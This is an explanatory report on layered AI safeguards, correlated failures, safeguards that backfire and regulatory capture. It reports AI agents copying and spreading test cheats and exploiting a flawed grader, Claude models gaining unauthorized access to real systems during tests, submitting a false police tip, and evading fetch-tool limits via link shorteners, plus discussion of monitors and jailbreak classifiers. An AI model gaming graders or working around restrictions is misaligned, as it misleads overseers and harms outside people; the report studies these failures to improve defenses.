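Claude Opus 5.5 didn't copy its teammates' cheating, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes, however, that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first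 cheat in most of the experiments.

Cheating can also start without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

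It is harder to tell how much agents influence one another in real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents found a message board with tips for cheating. They probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents may therefore have misbehaved together partly because they already shared the same tendencies, which would be a common cause rather than contagion.

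### What the layers depend on

Safeguards that look different can depend on the same supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during safety tests, all built by one outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, as is normal in such tests, so the tests relied mainly on isolation to keep the models out of real systems.

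Anthropic's first search for such cases missed one of the four, which the company found while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models and might have missed some of the same things they did.

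Different developers may also share weaknesses. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* had the impression that the recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, even though the companies approach alignment very differently. If so, switching to another company's model would offer less protection than one would expect from its separate safety program.

The most important dependency may be the limited capabilities of current models. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed on METR's behalf. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also thought the report was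 far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

The risk report makes several separate claims: the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given Anthropic's tests, and safeguards would probably reduce the harm from some kinds of misalignment. A model that could reliably tell tests from real use and hide its abilities might undermine all these claims at once. Anthropic lists stronger hidden abilities and greater awareness of tests among the report's limitations.

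This makes limited capability a weak basis for several layers. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Meanwhile, models are solving more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

### How to make layers differ

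Knight and Leveson advised programmers not to rely on chance for diversity. Hardware designers look for causes that could make their components fail together, then change the design to remove those causes or make them less likely. An AI developer could do the same by listing possible causes and checking which layers would still work after each one. A stolen employee password, a prompt that makes a dangerous request look innocent and a cut to the safety budget would each disable a different set of layers. If one of them would disable every layer, the developer knows to add a layer that would still work in that case.

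A second safeguard will usually be more independent of the first if it uses a different mechanism than if it only comes from a different supplier. Two language models from competing companies may both comply with a dangerous request when given the same excuse. But if an agent's account has no permission to delete a hospital's records, the agent can't use it to delete them, whatever the model has learned and however persuasive the prompt is. DNA screening is similarly independent of the chatbot.

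Vaid's results suggest that developers can also keep failures from spreading between agents by removing rejected cheats from shared records and warning other agents about a faulty test as soon as one agent finds it. Starting with a fresh agent may help too. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose earlier record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 percent cheated. Reviewers should probably reach their own verdicts before they see anyone else's, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't spread to the others.

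A less accurate safeguard can be the better one to add if it catches more of what the existing safeguards miss. Suppose the existing filter misses 20 percent of dangerous requests, and there are two candidates for a second filter. The first candidate misses only 10 percent of dangerous requests overall, but it misses half of those that get past the existing filter, so the pair would miss 10 percent. The second candidate misses 25 percent of dangerous requests, both overall and among those that get past the existing filter, so that pair would miss only 5 percent.

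### What to measure

To make that choice, a developer has to know how each layer handles the threats that the others miss. Normal operation hides much of this, because once one layer blocks a request, there may be no record of what the later layers would have done. In a test, the developer can send the same requests to every layer separately, record the verdicts and count the requests that every layer missed.

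In Anthropic's 2025 test, classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the jailbreaks that had got past refusal training. To tell whether the two layers fail independently, researchers would also need to know how often the classifiers would stop the jailbreaks that refusal training blocked. A rate near 95 percent would suggest independence, while a rate of 99.9 percent would mean that jailbreaks that beat refusal training are also unusually good at beating the classifiers.

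Heavy overlap is fairly easy to detect. In the example with four safeguards, 1,000 representative requests would produce about two joint misses if the layers were independent, but about 21 if β were 10 percent. Near-perfect protection is much harder to confirm. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one threat in a million gets through, testers would need to run about three million representative threats without a joint miss. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough to take it for granted.

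A large test set can also miss a common cause of failure that nobody thought to include. Testers can partly make up for this by breaking parts of a copy of the system, such as cutting off a shared data source to see which monitors stop working. Vaid recommends evaluating agents in groups where they can see one another's graded work, since tests of single agents would have missed most of the cheating.

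Outside evaluators could do much of this if developers gave them each layer's verdicts as well as the overall success rate. They would have to repeat the measurements for each new generation of models, because a layer that was independent of a weaker model may not be independent of a stronger one.

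## When safeguards cause failures of their own

Some layers of protection cause accidents that would not have happened without them. The arithmetic of shared failures leaves out this harm because it treats an extra layer as, at worst, adding no protection.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how safeguards can cause failures. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators don't expect and can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, leaving people little time to stop and think. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a university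 is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait.

A safety device adds another part to a system, with its own ways of failing and its own connections to the other parts. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They concluded from another instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

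Perrow called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from the way the system is built. An AI agent with a web browser has some of the same features. Its developer can't predict what every button on every website will do, and the agent may press many of them before anyone reads its logs.

### Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was a reactor near Detroit cooled by liquid sodium. Safety advisers worried that molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers put a cone there to spread the fuel out, and late in the project they covered the cone with zirconium plates.

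On October 5, 1966, a plate that had come loose blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms sounded, the operators shut the reactor down by hand, and no abnormal release reached the surroundings. The reactor did not restart until 1970.

In the nuclear engineers' five-level scheme, the plates belonged to the fourth level, which limits the damage from a severe accident. But they caused the kind of melting whose effects they were meant to limit. A device for rare emergencies spends nearly all its time in a plant that is running normally, so even a small chance that it will disrupt the plant can outweigh the protection it gives.

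### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. Running there lets it detect more and makes it harder for malware to switch off, but a crash in the kernel brings down the whole computer.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software a file of new instructions for detecting attacks. The instructions referred to 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last position, so the mismatch had never mattered. The new file required Falcon to check the missing item, so Falcon read memory outside the permitted area and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker missed the error because it was also designed for 21 pieces of data.

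The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1 percent of those running Windows, but they included machines at many airlines, banks and hospitals. Many crashed at every restart before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file from them one at a time. Disk encryption, a safeguard against theft, slowed the work because each encrypted machine needed its own recovery key.

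Some customers had set Falcon to install new versions of the program only after others had used them for a while. That setting didn't cover detection files, which went to everyone at once.

### More guards, less security

People can also make an extra safeguard backfire. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards might reduce security, and gave three reasons.

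One way safeguards can cause failures is common-cause error, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. Guards have access to what they protect, so each new guard could be a traitor who defeats the rest. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards shot and killed her. If one guard in 1,000 would turn, a team of 10 has about a 1 percent chance of including a traitor, and a team of 100 has nearly a 10 percent chance. An AI developer takes a similar risk whenever it gives another monitoring team or contractor access to a model's weights. Backup stores also carry this risk, and Arms Control Wonk (2009) applied Sagan's argument to reports that Pakistan might set up a second nuclear arsenal outside its normal depots.

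People may also leave the work to others, which Sagan called social shirking. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached the building that stores its uranium. They set off alarms, and guards inside heard hammering on the wall but assumed it was maintenance work. Similarly, Anthropic and its testing partner may each have thought the other had checked the internet connection before Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during safety tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two.

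Sagan's last reason is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they have a backup. The space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals at each joint. On the night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned that cold would stiffen the rubber. The company's managers approved the launch anyway, partly because they expected the second seal to hold if the first failed. But the cold affected both seals, and seven astronauts died.

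*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-cause error. A simulation can show that these mechanisms can outweigh the benefit of more guards, but not how often they do in real organizations. The design writer Don Norman thought that many attempts to improve security, by experts as well as amateurs, weaken it (*With safety and security, more can be less*, 2004).

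### Claude on real websites

Safety tests are safeguards too. They help a developer decide whether a model is ready for release and which protections it needs, as Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). But a realistic test of an agent that uses the web may have to run on the real web, which exposes people who never agreed to take part.

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network, it deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. The cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

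Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes other cases, which the company considers much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around a token or fee that restricted access to data. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

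The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. The spam label limited the damage, but it probably also made the failure harder to notice.

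Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic found the new cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July. He takes this as a sign that the company knew too little about what its models were doing in real time.

Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The link shorteners are a small example of the interactions Perrow described. A limit on the fetching tool was meant to restrict Claude, but combined with Claude's persistence, it led the model to use outside services.

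*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic had already added in August. It looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape a test environment or aggressively probe it. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. But it might miss an agent that has permission to browse and then submits the wrong form, because that agent is doing none of the things the classifier looks for.

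In October, the company went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. This was a fail-closed response, blocking harmless actions along with harmful ones because Anthropic could no longer rely on its controls to separate them. That seems reasonable, since further mistakes would have harmed many
outsiders, while the testing delays mainly affect Anthropic.

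The suspension could still cause problems. Tests on an imitation of the web may reveal less about how a model behaves on the real one, so some bad behavior may first appear once customers are using the model. Switching off access also helps only if the connection is actually off, which it wasn't in the tests that led to the break-ins. Before each test, engineers could check by trying to reach an outside computer from inside the test environment.

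### Organizations that rarely fail

Perrow's critics point to organizations that run dangerous, complicated systems with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied several of these "high-reliability organizations" in the 1980s, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing by signaling that something is wrong. Several people check the settings of the cables that catch the planes. Crews train constantly, and commanders encourage people to report their own mistakes. These practices make people less likely to leave a check to someone else.

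Sagan compared this research with Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and close calls with American nuclear weapons. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. It was watching the early-warning radar there so that commanders could still get information if they lost contact with the base. Sagan pointed out that if a bomb had gone off, commanders might have lost both the radar and the bomber and mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack. He still thought the military had done better than anyone could reasonably have expected. In a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

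AI developers could copy carrier crews' habits of reporting mistakes and letting anyone stop an operation. Matching the crews' results will probably be harder, because a carrier crew repeats the same maneuver thousands of times with equipment that changes far more slowly than AI models.

### Staged rollout and separation

A company can also limit the damage a faulty safeguard does. In a staged rollout, it sends a change to a small share of users, watches for problems, and continues only if it finds none. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 percent of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped before the rest received it. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for these files after the outage.

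The first group in a staged rollout has to be large enough to reveal a fault. If a change breaks one computer in 1,000, a group of 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that breaks. Staging works less well for failures that are hard to notice. A new filter that misses a rare kind of attack may seem to work perfectly for weeks. Staging also delays protection for everyone in the later groups, which matters if attackers are already using the flaw that an update fixes.

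Another way to limit the damage is to separate a safeguard from the thing it protects. After the outage, Microsoft began developing ways for security products to run outside the Windows kernel, where a crash would close the product but leave the computer running. But malware may be able to hide from such a product or switch it off more easily.

For web agents, the developer could put the controls on a separate computer between the test environment and the internet. This gateway could let an agent read pages but not submit forms. That would have stopped the false tip, though it might not have stopped Claude from reaching data behind a fee. The gateway should fail closed, since an interrupted test harms nobody outside the company, whereas a hospital computer's security software should usually fail open, because doctors need the computer.

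### When one more layer is worth adding

An extra layer of safeguards is worth adding if the harm it prevents that existing layers would miss is greater than the harm it causes plus the cost of running it. A layer can cause harm by creating accidents of its own, by blocking legitimate work (as overcautious classifiers do), and by making people less careful because they trust it.

Suppose that ten attacks a year get past a company's existing defenses, and each costs $1 million. A new layer would stop half of them, saving $5 million a year. But it also has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an outage that costs $300 million, an average of $3 million a year. Ignoring running costs, the layer still saves an average of $2 million a year. If staff become less careful and the number of attacks that reach the new layer rises from ten to 14, seven get through. The company then loses $7 million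 a year to attacks and an average of $3 million to outages, for the same $10 million total as before it added the layer.

A staged rollout could confine the outage to 1 percent of the company's computers. If that cut the cost in proportion, the average loss from outages would fall to $30,000 a year, and the layer would save almost $3 million a year even with the less careful staff.

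## Can the gatekeeper be captured or misused?

How well a safeguard works also depends on who runs it. A licensing agency with a good test can still approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, for three reasons: capture by industry, political misuse by those in office, and incapacity (a lack of the staff, knowledge or procedures to do its job).

These failures can look the same from outside. Suppose an agency licenses a model that then helps someone attack a hospital. The agency's examiners may have hoped for jobs with the developer, obeyed a call from the White House, or misunderstood the test results. Fixing one failure can also make another worse. Keeping examiners away from industry reduces the risk of capture but cuts them off from the people who know most about the technology. Shielding the agency from the president makes political misuse harder, but also makes it harder to dismiss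 officials the industry has won over.

### The theory of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek out regulation themselves, because the state can keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. His account challenged the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

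Companies tend to win fights over regulation because the gains go to a few of them and the losses are spread across many people. Suppose that each year a rule earns five AI developers an extra $200 million each and costs 250 million people $4 each. The totals are equal, but each developer can afford lobbyists and lawyers, and hardly anyone will spend an evening reading about a rule to save $4. On this theory, large developers might welcome expensive safety tests that start-ups can't afford.

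The theory doesn't explain everything. In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines, although most of the big ones objected, and it later closed the board.

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and the historian David Moss thought that people diagnosed capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they argued that anyone alleging capture should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately acted to cause this shift and plausibly succeeded. Agreement between a regulator and a company isn't enough to show capture, since both the developer and the public benefit when examiners approve a safe and useful model.

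Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, the industry has skewed the rules in its favor, but they still do more good than harm, so abolishing the agency would be a mistake.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how capture might happen in their field. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies fund or hire the researchers officials rely on. Nine mentioned companies' control over information.

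The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. Stigler's airlines did nearly the opposite, using strict rules to keep rivals out. If the experts are right, a country can't avoid capture just by declining to create a licensing agency, because companies may have captured that decision too. But 17 interviews can only show what well-placed people believe, and they don't prove any particular case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

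### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case in which the gatekeeper, the US Federal Aviation Administration, had come to depend on the company it oversaw. Two of the planes crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted farther forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the plane handle like its predecessors. It pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, which made that sensor a single point of failure. On both flights it gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again and again, and the pilots lost control.

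The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliners, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The agency has done this for decades because it has never had enough engineers to inspect everything itself. But under the system in force when Boeing designed the MAX, Boeing chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the work of about 1,500 such employees. Congressional investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the employees who responded reported undue pressure.

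During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company had a financial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

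The evidence of capture is considerable but incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Few people would dispute that the public interest required a plane that one faulty sensor could not bring down. Policy had moved away from that interest, and the industry had lobbied for the change. Less than a month before the first crash, President Trump signed a law that expanded delegation further. Yet Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set training requirements, and a company has little need to deceive a regulator that already does what it wants. The FAA's lack of capacity explains at least as much as capture does, because the agency had delegated so much of the work that its own staff no longer knew which questions to ask.

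AI developers are in a similar position to Boeing. They run most of the tests for dangerous abilities on their own models, and they know about late changes before anyone else.

### Release controls in 2026

The US government began acting as a gatekeeper for frontier models in June 2026, although no law had made it one. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had talked that spring of an "FDA for AI". An early draft of the president's executive order would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release. President Trump was due to sign a version on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

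The order Trump signed on June 2 cut the 90 days to 30 and stated that it did not create a mandatory license. It also told agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in California as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had received only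 verbal evidence by then. Anthropic cut off every customer that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". The Center for American Progress reports that the administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

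The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised to provide significant computing power for government testing and staff to work alongside government evaluators.

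The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. But it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the president to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), but it was still secret on October 6.

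### The security case and the criticism

The government had a serious reason to act. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model and nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, would have given those abilities to anyone with an account. The June order already treated AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

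An official who hears of a jailbreak three days after a release can't yet know how much it lets users do. Suspending access for a couple of weeks is disruptive, but it's easier to reverse than an attack on a power grid, which the government can't undo. There are also good reasons for some secrecy, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that the president had come to decide, without clear authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret, what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly giving its own party's national committee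 early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style licensing for AI but considers the informal version worse in some ways. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, under powers Congress has defined, and companies can challenge its reasons. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the alleged jailbreak from the press. Cato also points out that the information came from another private company. It was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so sabotage seems unlikely in this case. But a secret process would make it easy for a company to get a competitor's product taken off the market.

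The Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to act. Cato wants clear rules that apply only to significant risks. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Stigler might have been suspicious of a leading company asking for regulation, but in June Anthropic lost its best product for more than two weeks, partly because no such process existed.

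### Which failures the record shows

The best evidence is that the government lacked the capacity to act as gatekeeper. It acted seven weeks before its own framework was due, when no one had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Its order barred users by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check, so it also shut out the American security teams that the administration wanted to help. Anthropic's tests suggested that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Cato found no public report of an expert evaluation on the government's side.

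The public record doesn't show political misuse, but it does show that the government had an opportunity and a possible motive. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic also received an order, while OpenAI received a request. However, the government delayed OpenAI's model too and lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, and Anthropic said at the time that it believed the order was a misunderstanding. These facts are only mildly reassuring, because the process was so secretive that a vindictive decision might have left much the same public record.

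Capture by industry is also unproven. The cut from 90 days to 30 is the most suggestive evidence. The Washington Times (2026) noted that others attributed the opposition to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, so there is some evidence that industry figures acted and policy then moved their way. It is much less clear that the change went against the public interest, because a longer wait would have delayed models that network defenders needed, and companies were reportedly concerned that it might stop them from sharing models with allied countries for safety testing. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI reportedly supported the order. The government later shut down Anthropic's newest models, which a government captured by the industry would be very unlikely to do.

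Later events are closer to what Stigler described. Large companies have read the secret framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's promises of staff and computing power may improve government tests, but they also make the testers dependent on a company they are testing, as the FAA was on Boeing. Neither fact proves capture, but both make it easier in the future.

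### Would several gatekeepers be better?

Dividing authority among several bodies is the usual answer to a gatekeeper that goes wrong. Whether it helps depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose there are three regulators. Each has a 20 percent chance of being under industry's control, in which case it approves a dangerous model, and a 10 percent chance of being under political control, in which case it refuses a safe model from a company the government dislikes. Otherwise it decides correctly. If the three go wrong independently, the results are:

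| Rule for releasing a model | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a disfavored company's safe model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27% |
| Any one can approve | 49% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10% | 3% |

Giving each of three regulators a veto nearly eliminates the danger from capture but makes political misuse much more likely to succeed. Letting companies choose any one of the three has the opposite effect. Only majority approval improves on a single regulator in both respects, and its advantage shrinks if the regulators tend to be captured or misused at the same time.

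Several agencies may well be captured together. A lobbyist has to approach each agency separately, but several of the channels described by the experts in Wei and colleagues' study reach all the agencies at once. If companies fund most of the research on AI risk, every regulator reads the same papers. Agencies also copy one another. Before the 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities elsewhere relied heavily on the FAA's certification, so having many of them added little protection. Their independence mattered only after the second crash, when China grounded the plane the next day and many other countries followed before the United States did.

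American banking shows the risk of letting companies choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its federal supervisor to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The institutions it supervised funded the office through fees, and Washington Mutual alone supplied up to 15 percent of its revenue. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

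### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and each developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed company. These companies would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the license of any that missed its targets.

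Using private regulators deals with incapacity better than most proposals do, because they can pay specialists far more than a government agency can and can change their tests without waiting for a new rule. It also offers some protection from political misuse, since a developer treated unfairly by one regulator can go to another. But a developer can also leave a regulator for being strict. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results.

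The government can judge private regulators by their results when harms are common, as with fraud, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have a visibly worse record. This works poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 5 percent chance. After five years, there is still about a 74 percent chance that neither group has caused one. The government then couldn't tell the regulators apart by their records, though developers would know which was easier to satisfy. For such risks, the government would need to inspect the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

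### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Auditors cannot license anything, but they face the same conflict of interest because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report carries a 50 percent chance of losing the contract, writing one costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the penalty for a false clean report is $50 million, a purely selfish auditor will be honest only if the chance of exposure is above 10 percent.

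In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing these incentives works. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

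This is unusually good evidence that who pays an auditor matters, although the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The approach will be harder to copy in AI because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability, whereas anyone with the right instrument can repeat a measurement of smoke from a chimney.

Financial auditors have also had conflicts of interest because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a board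 to inspect audit firms.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, uses part of this structure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is supposed to have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

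The accord had no dates until December 3. By the end of December, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

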